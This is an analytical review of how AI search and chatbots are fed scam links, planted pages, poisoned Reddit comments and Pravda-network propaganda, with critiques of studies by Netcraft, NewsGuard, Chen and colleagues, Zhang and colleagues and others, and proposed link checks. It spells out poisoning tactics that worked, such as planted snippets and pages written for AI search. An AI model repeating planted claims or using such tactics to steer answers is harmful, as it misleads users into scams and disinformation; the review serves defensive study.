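In another case from Netcraft's 2025 report, someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, and the top link led to a fake one on Google Sites, a free hosting service. Netcraft says this "wasn't SEO, it was AI". However, the page existed and Perplexity searches the web, so the chatbot more likely retrieved the address than invented it. Netcraft doesn't explain how the page became the top link.

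In June 2026, Netcraft tested AI search in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Its report, *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, covers 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the answers (roughly 49) and made up 0.28% of all links (roughly 58). In one Copilot answer, the first link was a phishing page imitating Wells Fargo. Perplexity returned the most malicious results, but Netcraft doesn't give separate rates for the four services or explain how it decided that a link was malicious.

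Netcraft's two tests can't establish that the threat has moved from invented addresses to live sites run by attackers, though Netcraft presents them as evidence that it has. The first test used models without web search and the second used search products, so one would expect a shift from made-up addresses to real pages even if attackers had changed nothing. The percentages also measure different things, since the first test counted distinct domains and the second counted answers and links.

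When a chatbot gives out a scam address, it is sometimes hard to tell whether it found the address through web search or invented it. Trend Micro's researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the official website of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and it sometimes gave them the address of a scam site. They suspected the model had invented the address, but their data showed that ChatGPT had sent several other users to the same site. ChatGPT might have found a planted page through web search, or a scammer might have registered an address the model kept inventing. An investigator could check whether the address appears in the sources the answer cites, and whether the model gave it before anyone registered the domain.

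The brand protection company Podqi collected 6,795 answers to shopping questions about 151 brands from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026 and found a risky website in about 9% of them, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). That figure combines live and dead sites. Of the 718 domains Podqi classed as risky, 351 were suspected impostors and 367 were dead. The dead domains were not necessarily defrauding anyone, but somebody else could register them later.

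Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that of the chatbot answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Questions about regional websites and international delivery produced risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. According to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*, chatbots named regional stores for brands that had no official shop in the country concerned. Such a question is a data void, because the brand has no page of its own to compete with the impostor's. Google responded that Gemini provides source links so that users can verify its answers, but the links are little help when the source is the fake shop.

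The security company ESET reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT was "routinely" directing users to unsafe sites. A note to its press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026), says that ESET monitored addresses and other content in ChatGPT's outputs for 30 days and counted, among other things, links already on its blocklists. Without the number of links or answers, readers can't judge whether "routinely" is fair. ESET also has a commercial interest, because earlier that year it previewed its own browser tool for inspecting chatbot conversations.

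### SolanaApis and the appearance of an established product

The attackers behind SolanaApis put more work into their deception than a lookalike login page requires. They imitated a genuine application programming interface (API), a set of commands that programmers use to connect their software to another system, in this case the Solana blockchain. Netcraft found that a program using the fake API sent its transactions directly to the attackers' wallet.

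To make the interface look established, the attackers published blog tutorials, forum questions with answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake accounts shared a trading program with the malicious interface hidden inside. The accounts had biographies, profile pictures, social media links and a credible history of coding activity. A programmer checking the interface could therefore find several sources that seemed independent but were all created by the attackers.

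Netcraft found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which appeared to have been built with AI coding tools. It takes this as proof that the campaign reached programmers through AI-generated suggestions. That is possible, but Netcraft does not show an assistant recommending SolanaApis, and a programmer could have found the code on GitHub, copied it and used an AI tool for the rest of the project. Netcraft also gives no evidence for its claim that the copied code is now feeding back into model training.

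Other work makes the route plausible. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which describes a method for auditing models, warns that models can put malicious addresses into code in response to developer-style requests. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) mentions a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after following code generated by ChatGPT Search. An address inside code is easier to miss than a link in a sentence because the user may run the code without reading every line.

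### Checking the links before the user sees them

After Netcraft's first test, Information Security Buzz asked other security companies for remedies. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace suggested allowing only addresses that come from a source rather than the model's memory. This would remove most invented addresses, but it would still allow a phishing page that AI search has retrieved, because that page is itself a source. Gal Moyal of Noma Security proposed confirming who owns a domain and checking its reputation before recommending it for a login.

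An application could also look up when someone registered the domain. A bank's login page on a domain three weeks old deserves suspicion, and an unregistered domain has no registration date at all. The three checks would have worked differently on the cases above:

| Address in the answer | Domain age | Register of official domains | Link reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented and unregistered | Stops it | Stops it | Probably has no record |
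| Fake HWMonitor download site | Stops it if the domain is new | Stops it if the register covers HWMonitor | Stops it once someone has reported it |
| Fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites | Misses it, because Google's domain is old | Stops it | Stops it if the list includes the full address |
| SolanaApis | Stops it if the domain is new | Stops it if the register covers Solana's interfaces | Stops it once someone has reported it |

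Domain age is easy to check, but an age limit raises false alarms for every new business, and an attacker can get around it by registering a domain months ahead. Microsoft doesn't give registration dates for the campaign's domains, so it's unclear how many of them an age limit would have blocked. It recommends a similar rule for Windows computers, which blocks programs unless they are common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. That rule applies to the downloaded file, after the chatbot has answered.

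A register of official domains gives the clearest result because it shows directly whether an address belongs to the brand. Keeping a complete register is feasible for a few thousand banks and retailers, but would be much harder for every free utility and regional shop. For Podqi's questions about regional stores, the register would also have to record the countries where a brand has no shop. If the register has no entry for a company, the application could decline to name a login page.

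A link reputation check compares each address with lists of known malicious sites. ESET counted addresses that its own systems had already blocked, which suggests that such a check would have removed some bad links. Malwarebytes (2026) lets people check suspicious links inside ChatGPT, but this won't help users who trust the answer and so don't ask for a check. To protect them, the application would have to check every link automatically, including those inside code.

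Stricter automatic filters can block many harmless links. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* tested a defence that combined a language model, which rewrites risky content, with a detector for malicious addresses. It dealt with about 83% of high-risk responses but, on average, labelled 34.42% of harmless addresses malicious. If 0.28% of links are malicious, as in Netcraft's June test, 10,000 links include 28 malicious ones and 9,972 harmless ones. A filter with a 34.42% false-alarm rate would block about 3,430 harmless links, more than 120 for every malicious one, even if it caught all 28. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block about 10 harmless links.

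An attacker may register an invented domain after the chatbot writes its answer and host a phishing page there by the time the user returns to the saved conversation. An application that keeps old answers should therefore check a link again when someone clicks on it.

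## Tests of how easily a planted web page reaches AI search

The scam numbers and fake login pages show that planted pages can reach AI search, but they don't show how much effort that takes. BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested this in February 2026 by publishing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event he had made up. The others on the list were fictional people and real reporters who had let him use their names.

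Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews copied the page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim at first, but Gizmodo's reporter couldn't tell whether it was better at assessing the page or just slower to pick it up.

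That difference matters for every test of this kind, because the search must return a planted page and the model must then use it. If the model never gives the attacker's answer without the page, the attack success rate (the share of questions on which the system gives that answer) is

P(answer) = P(retrieved) × P(answer | retrieved)

If a search returns a planted page for 60% of questions and the page sways the model's answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 30% of questions. Researchers who give the page directly to the model measure only the second rate. Germain's page had to pass both steps on the live web, but he reports no success rate for either.

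### A question nobody else had answered

Germain's page had almost no competition because the question was a data void. Gizmodo looked up Google's search trends for the subject and found a flat line, so hardly anyone had ever searched for it. Search trends don't count pages, but few people write about a subject that nobody looks up. ChatGPT and Google's systems used the one page they found, though they could have said that they had found nothing reliable.

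Germain did the same with an article about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. While interviewing him, Scientific American's Kendra Pierre-Louis typed the question into Google, and the AI Overview named two of his officers, one in Portland and one in Miami.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to take the hot-dog title from Germain. Her article ranked her first at a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his page was by then backed up by a BBC article and several blog posts. The BBC article repeated his claim, although it said the claim was false. If he is right, Notopoulos had to compete with existing coverage, which Germain had not. This was a single attempt, and the explanation is Germain's own.

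The answers later changed again. When Gizmodo asked, Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT produced a list of hypothetical champions and, when asked for real data, attributed Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have intervened, or their systems may have retrieved accurate press coverage. ChatGPT linked to some of the later coverage, which fits the second explanation.

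Commercial questions can be close to data voids even when many pages address them, because most of the pages come from people or companies with something to sell. Gizmodo lists examples that Germain found. AI answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies. Google's AI also repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Germain mentions an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best of" questions cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first.

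### What Google changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the two versions. The old one covered techniques for deceiving users or pushing content up the rankings, and the new one also covers attempts to manipulate AI-written answers in Google Search. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change to the BBC's investigation, but Google says it only clarified rules that it was already enforcing.

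According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, search marketers had noticed by May 2025 that AI Overviews were citing companies' lists of the "best" firms in their own industry. On the day of the policy change, Google (2026) also announced a guide for website owners on how to appear in its AI features. Google therefore accepts GEO in general but objects to some methods.

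A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Many of the practices that Google lists leave traces that software can look for, such as hidden text, stuffed keywords, link schemes and large numbers of near-identical pages. Germain's article about hot dogs worked without any of these. It broke the new rule because of his intent, which a program can't determine from the page. A human reviewer could work it out, but probably only after someone had complained.

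### Known spam on questions with many answers

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, using spam that had already worked on Google. "Black-hat" SEO breaks search engines' rules. The team entered 11,800 keywords into Google, saved the top 50 results for each and ran classifiers over them to find sites using five well-known tricks: mixing illicit promotion into copied legitimate text, redirecting visitors from a respected site, showing search engines a different page from the one people see, stuffing pages with trending terms, and building networks of sites that link to each other. They kept 200 sites for each trick and paired each site with the keyword that had returned it on Google.

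They then submitted each of the 1,000 keywords three times to nine AI search systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source ones. Each spam site competed with the rest of the web. Chen and colleagues divide AI search into three phases. In the understanding phase, the system decides whether to search and usually rewrites the question into its own queries. In the retrieval phase, it fetches pages and reranks them. In the summarising phase, it writes the answer and chooses which sources to cite. An attack counted as successful if the final answer cited the spam site.

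| Phase | Share of arriving attacks blocked | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | about 15 |
| Summarising | 85.2% | about 2 |

Together the phases blocked 99.78% of attacks, a figure that comes from multiplying averages. The results for each system work out to about 16 successful attacks per 1,000 on Komo, 6 on Perplexity and none on ChatGPT. Keyword stuffing never succeeded. The copied-text trick succeeded most often, getting about 9 of the 200 sites through on Komo.

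The AI search systems slightly reworded each question before searching, which explains part of the result. When the team entered the reworded queries into Google, 98.16% no longer returned the spam site. The spammers had apparently tuned their pages to the exact wording of the original queries.

ChatGPT stopped 75.8% of the attacks before searching, but fewer than a third of those were refusals on safety grounds. The rest were stopped by accident, because ChatGPT mistook the bare keyword for a statement and replied without searching. A user who typed a full question would probably not be protected.

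The 98.2% at retrieval is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A spam site could have been anywhere in Google's top 50, and an AI search system that picked ten of those 50 pages at random would leave out 80% of them, spam or harmless. Chen and colleagues don't report how often harmless sites from the same lists were left out, so readers can't tell how much of the figure reflects resistance to spam and how much reflects reading fewer pages.

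Other bad pages could also take a blocked site's place. The open-source system Open WebUI blocked 96.0% of the benchmark's sites at retrieval, but when the team searched for illegal goods and services, 10.98% of the pages it retrieved were illicit. The share fell to 0.23% among its final references. For this system, at least, the summarising phase did more of the filtering than the overall figures suggest.

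The study tested ChatGPT using gpt-4o-mini and Gemini using Gemini 1.5, both well behind the models of 2026. It left out Google's AI Overviews because it was not reliably available at the time. AI Overviews repeated Germain's ranking and gave out some of the scam numbers, so the 99.78% figure excludes one of the systems that attackers have most visibly fooled.

### Pages written for AI search

Chen and colleagues then tested seven tactics aimed at AI search. They built 450 blog sites, each promoting a different invented brand of the same kind of product. Fifty sites were plain, 50 used the copied-text trick, and 50 used each of the seven new tactics. One tactic filled the page with queries that an AI search system was likely to generate. Another halved the average paragraph length, which many honest web editors also do.

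The team asked each system ten times for product recommendations and told it to search only the team's own domain. This kept the invented brands out of other people's answers, but it also meant that the test sites competed only with each other. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the addresses. Open WebUI retrieved some of the sites but recommended none.

According to the study's summary, the two tactics described above doubled the baseline manipulation rate. The underlying figures are each group's share of all successful attacks, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the tactics made no difference, each of the nine groups would account for about 11% of the successes.

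| System | Plain sites | Predicted queries | Short paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Komo | 2.4% | 26.8% | 41.5% |
| Khoj | 15.3% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| STORM | 14.0% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Perplexica | 19.4% | 0% | 51.6% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 24.3% | 59.5% |

In these final answers, short paragraphs gave sites at least twice the share of plain sites on four of the six systems, and predicted queries did so on three. Predicted queries gave sites a smaller share than plain sites on Perplexica, and short paragraphs did the same on STORM.

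The study reports no absolute success rate for any tactic, and some of the totals look small. Perplexity's shares are all multiples of 12.5%, which would fit as few as eight recommendations across all 450 sites. The experiment gives some idea of which planted pages beat other planted pages, but it can't show how often any of them would beat a real manufacturer's page.

### A comment on a page that already ranks

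An attacker can avoid most of the competition for search rankings by adding text to a page that search engines already favour. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell, 2026) tested this on three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or finding brunch, between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, more than half of them on Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

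The researchers simulated the planted text rather than posting anything on Reddit. They placed software between the agent and its search results. When a live search returned a chosen page, the software added promotional text for a fictional business to what the agent received. If the search didn't return the page, the software added nothing. In the main test, they added about 13 words to one page's search snippet, the extract of around 25 words that accompanies a result.

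| Agent | Page retrieved | Business named, if page retrieved | Business named, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The share was 22–37% of all generated reports and 38–51% of those for which the agent had retrieved the page. The paper's abstract gives the second range as a share of the generated reports, without that condition. Adding text to three pages instead of one raised the share of all reports to 33–46%. In one example, Co-STORM told a user looking for Mexican food near Austin that a nonexistent restaurant was "highly recommended", and cited Reddit.

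The snippet test assumes that Google would choose the attacker's 13 words for its extract, which an attacker can't count on. A second test instead gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted words made up only 0.5–3.9% of the retrieved text, but the business still appeared in 18–31% of all reports. This test used three pages per topic, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

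Zhang and colleagues also chose their target pages from the agents' earlier searches on the same questions. A real attacker would have to guess them from ordinary Google results, and the forum's moderators would have to leave the comment up until a search engine indexed it. But the researchers always put their text last, the worst position for an attacker.

Results varied by topic. After retrieving the page, agents recommended a fictional roadside assistance service 45–100% of the time, depending on the agent, but a fictional cryptocurrency investment only 0–30% of the time. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about recommending an unknown cryptocurrency. The attack could not begin for weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-written pages came up repeatedly. The researchers think that sources such as health authorities dominate those results. In a separate test with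 a more varied set of 460 supplement questions, Co-STORM retrieved a poisoned page for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound for 10%.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* said the finding applied to the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Zhang and colleagues did not attack OpenAI's or Google's products, because that would have required actually publishing the false text. They only counted the products' citations. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites, while OpenAI Deep Research took 3 of 748 (0.4%). After an early draft became public, moderators of a supplements forum said people were already trying such attacks there, and changed their rules.

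Google's spam policies help explain why scammers' PDFs on university websites rank so well. Google says in them that it generally presumes a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. The policies forbid placing third-party content on a site mainly to exploit the site's ranking, but exempt forums and comment sections, where outsiders are supposed to write.

An agent could ignore all user-written sites. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score captures what readers lose, such as a customer's account of a cancellation call.

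### When the model already has the page

In *Poisoning the Well*, researchers at the software company Salesforce measured what models do with a false document after receiving it. They gave two of OpenAI's open-weight models 641 hard research questions. For each question, they had a wrong answer and a document that supported it. In the first experiment, they inserted the document directly into the search results, so it did not have to compete with other pages for a place there. The models gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. The models also searched less than usual and reported more confidence in their answers, even when they had looked for supporting evidence and found none.

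The researchers then put the documents into a collection of more than 100,000 others and had the models search it. The larger model now gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions. The figure was 18.5% when each document supported only one fact from the question, as an attacker who didn't know the exact wording might write. If the model still gave the planted answer 80% of the time when it found the document, it found the document for about 29% of the questions (0.229 ÷ 0.8).

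Salesforce calls this second experiment "in-the-wild", but it used a local document collection. The search method was BM25, a formula that matches keywords and ignores links, domain reputation and spam. The result therefore applies more to a company's document store than to the web. The questions were also so hard that the larger model answered only 21.9% of them correctly without any poisoning. For most of them, it had no good answer to weigh against the planted one, much as in a data void. Salesforce sells AI agents and uses the article to promote its own protective layer for them.

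Zhang and colleagues' agents accepted the planted text less often, in 38–51% of the reports for which they had retrieved it. The planted text was much shorter, and the agents were usually making recommendations, where a false entry has to compete with several real ones.

### Competition or spam detection

The results of Germain and of Chen and colleagues are compatible, because the benchmark's spam sites came from long lists of Google results, while Germain's article had no rivals. Together, they suggest that a plain false page will usually succeed in a data void but fail on a question that many good pages answer, unless the false claim is on a page or domain that already ranks well. That exception would cover the scam number for Swiss International Air Lines, which got through on a common question.

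The tests don't show why the spam sites failed. The search systems may have detected them as spam, in which case the same tricks should also fail in a data void, where a planted page has little competition. But if better pages crowded them out, users would lose that protection in a data void, and a developer would do better to have the system flag answers that rest on a single source.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would pick, say, 40 harmless facts that no web page mentions, such as the year a village built its footbridge. For each fact they would publish one page with a wrong answer, writing half of these pages plainly and using known spam tricks in the other half. For some facts they would also publish one, five or twenty accurate pages on separate sites, and for the rest none. They would then ask several AI search systems unrestricted questions about the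 facts, record whether each system retrieved the false page and whether it repeated the wrong answer, and take the pages down afterwards.

If competition decides the outcome, the plain and spammy pages should both do well when they are alone and worse as accurate pages appear. If spam detection decides it, the spammy pages should fail even when they are alone. The number of facts tested matters more than how often the researchers ask about each one, because repeated questions about the same bridge aren't independent tests.

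The hardest part of such a test would be seeing what each system retrieved. Chen and colleagues could see this for Perplexity and Komo but not for ChatGPT or Gemini, which showed only the sources they cited. On those two, a page the model had read but not cited would look the same as one the search never found.

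## The Pravda network and the route into training data

The Pravda network relies on volume, whereas Germain fooled AI search with a single page on a subject nobody else had written about. The network is a group of automated websites, named after the Russian word for truth, that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and says that TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. All of the sites' content comes from Telegram channels and state media such as RT and TASS, and the machine translations contain mistakes.

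In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project (ASP), a US nonprofit, claimed that the network's most likely audience was software. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) calls the network's technique "LLM grooming", which means publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb and repeat it.

### How much the network publishes

The usually cited estimate is that the Pravda network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. It comes from the American Sunlight Project (ASP), which picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours in early 2025. The counts ranged from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. ASP then scaled up the mean of 213.4 articles per site to the whole network and a full year.

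The Serbian site supplied more than half of the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million. But the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. ASP therefore considers its figure an underestimate. That is plausible, but ASP extrapolated the figure from ten sites over two days.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) soon presented the earlier estimate as a firm count of articles in 2024 and said that they are now "incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots cited 92 different Pravda articles in its own test.

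Parts of the network may have slowed down. The German public broadcaster NDR found that the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day. In June 2026 the site averaged 100 a day, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

### Whether it aims at language models

ASP infers the network's purpose mainly from how badly it serves people. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. RT, by contrast, runs a polished website. ASP reasons that a network seeking human readers would have tried harder to attract them. It also takes the sites' use of SEO as a sign of interest in automated crawlers, though SEO also helps sites reach human readers.

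The timing is weaker evidence. ASP says the network began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but dates its founding to early 2022 in a footnote to the same report. NewsGuard dates it to April 2022. ASP's two dates may differ because it treats Pravda as part of a larger group of sites called Portal Kombat. If either 2022 date is right, the network is older than ChatGPT.

ASP lists two other possible motives, which could operate alongside the first. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people come across their claims, or to make a claim more believable by repeating it in several places. Money could also explain a lot, since a contractor paid per article would have little reason to fix the scrolling. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

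John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, stated the aim openly at a conference there in January 2025, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Bloomberg found more detailed plans by the sanctioned Russian firm Social Design Agency among 73 leaked documents. One planned project for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages and regular edits to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* (2026). This evidence shows that people working for Russian interests have had the idea, but not that TigerWeb built the Pravda sites for that purpose. NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" that this was the purpose, while ASP says only that it "appears" to have been.

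### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its analysts presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites. An earlier NewsGuard audit, in mid-2024, had found that chatbots repeated false claims from Dougan's fake local news sites 32% of the time.

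Alyukov and colleagues published their much lower figure in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, in four separate sessions per chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

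Much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which invites a model to supply a reason for something that didn't happen, and six of the ten chatbots did so. The academic team asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no, followed by an explanation and sources, so a model could answer no.

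The mix of questions in an audit can greatly change its headline rate. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 30% of answers to questions that assume the claim is true, and 65% of answers to requests for misinformation. The overall rate would be 33% in an audit with equal numbers of each type, but 5% in an audit with only neutral questions. NewsGuard did not publish its rates by type of question, so nobody can compare its rate for neutral questions with the academic result.

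Different scoring rules widened the gap between the two studies' results. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

Even so, wording and scoring may not explain everything. Both teams asked, in the same words, whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. The video of the burning was staged, but four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots presented the event as fact. NewsGuard also tested six brands that the academics left out and ran its test some weeks earlier.

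### The data-void explanation

According to the academic study, chatbots link to the Pravda network when they find little else. The team asked three general questions about claims that the mainstream press had covered and debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. Another five questions were about specific claims that the team had seen only in Pravda stories, such as that the Pentagon runs 13 laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers linked to a Pravda site. The other 14 links came from the five questions taken from NewsGuard.

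The 8% average combines very different results for the four chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues' appendices show that Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. On three questions, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight sessions, so a user who asked it one of those questions would probably have received a Pravda link. The 416 answers cover just 13 questions, and a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

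The study presents data voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation, but the two are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, though they doubt that Pravda does, because its sites translate material regardless of whether the Western press covers it. That is a good reason to doubt careful targeting, but it is less relevant to the network's effect. A network that copies everything its sources publish will end up with pages on many obscure subjects, and those pages can fill data voids whether or not anyone planned it.

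### Audits from 2026

In its October 2026 brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates disinformation risk on websites, tested chatbots only on data voids. It built its questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

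These rates include answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one and Mistral did so in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Across eight answers, Mistral ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

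In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported on how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice across 3,000 answers. The foundation, a sanctioned outlet founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, is separate from the Pravda network. About one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), which relays a report in The Observer. Another 31% used the outlet's narratives without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

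| Audit | Models | Answers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | Neutral, leading and malicious prompts | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | Yes-or-no questions | 5% supported it |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | Claims from a different Russian outlet | About 17% supported or amplified it |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 256 | Questions built from data voids | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

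The table can't show whether chatbots improved or got worse between 2025 and 2026, because no two rows use the same questions and scoring. NDR's test gives a lower figure for links to the Pravda network itself, which chatbots cited as a source for only 2 of 30 questions.

### Whether the model learned the claim or looked it up

A chatbot can get a false claim from a page it has just retrieved or from its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The claim is much harder to remove from the weights.

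Some of the false answers almost certainly came from retrieval. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Mistral stated in August 2026 that Russia had taken Volnoye, a claim Russia's defence ministry had made in July. Developers normally finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so neither claim was likely to have been in the training text.

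Links to Pravda are poor evidence of what a model learned in training, because chatbots find the pages they link to by searching the web. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared for all kinds of questions. But a model that had learned a false claim in training could state it without linking to anything. The lack of Pravda links on well-covered subjects mainly shows that the search found better pages.

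In the study, Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have learned those claims in training, read them on pages it didn't list, or guessed. When asked the same question again, it changed its verdict 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots, which fits guessing better than a claim firmly learned in training. The researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search, as ordinary users do, so they couldn't tell these causes apart.

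A better test would be to ask every question twice, once with web search switched off. A false answer that appears only with search on comes from retrieval. If it also appears with search off, it could come from the weights or from guessing. To distinguish between these, the researchers would need control claims that are equally specific but have never been published. For example, they could compare the claim about 13 laboratories in Armenia with an invented claim about nine laboratories in a country no propagandist has mentioned. If the model agrees with both equally readily, it is probably just agreeing with the question. If it agrees much more often with the published claim, it has probably learned that claim.

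That would still not show that the model learned the claim from Pravda, since the network copies material from RT, Telegram and elsewhere. To show that, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the network's pages, then compare their answers with search switched off.

GDI tried a simpler test of retrieval by blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites turned up in 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and in one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. GDI says the sample is too small to show a difference. If the result held up in a larger test, it could mean that other sites carry the same claims, that the model had learned them in training, or that it was following the wording of the question.

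A false or missing answer can also arise after the model has finished writing. An audit by the Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome found that Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, wrote a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre and then replaced it with a refusal. 24 Kanal's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that a 17-second video shows the switch. Such a refusal need not come from the model's weights or a poisoned page, since the operator can filter what users see.

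### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for pages from the Pravda sites in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site makes collection easy by giving crawlers a sitemap, a file that lists its pages.

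DFRLab says that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not been further trained to act as an assistant. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so DFRLab could not test its prediction.

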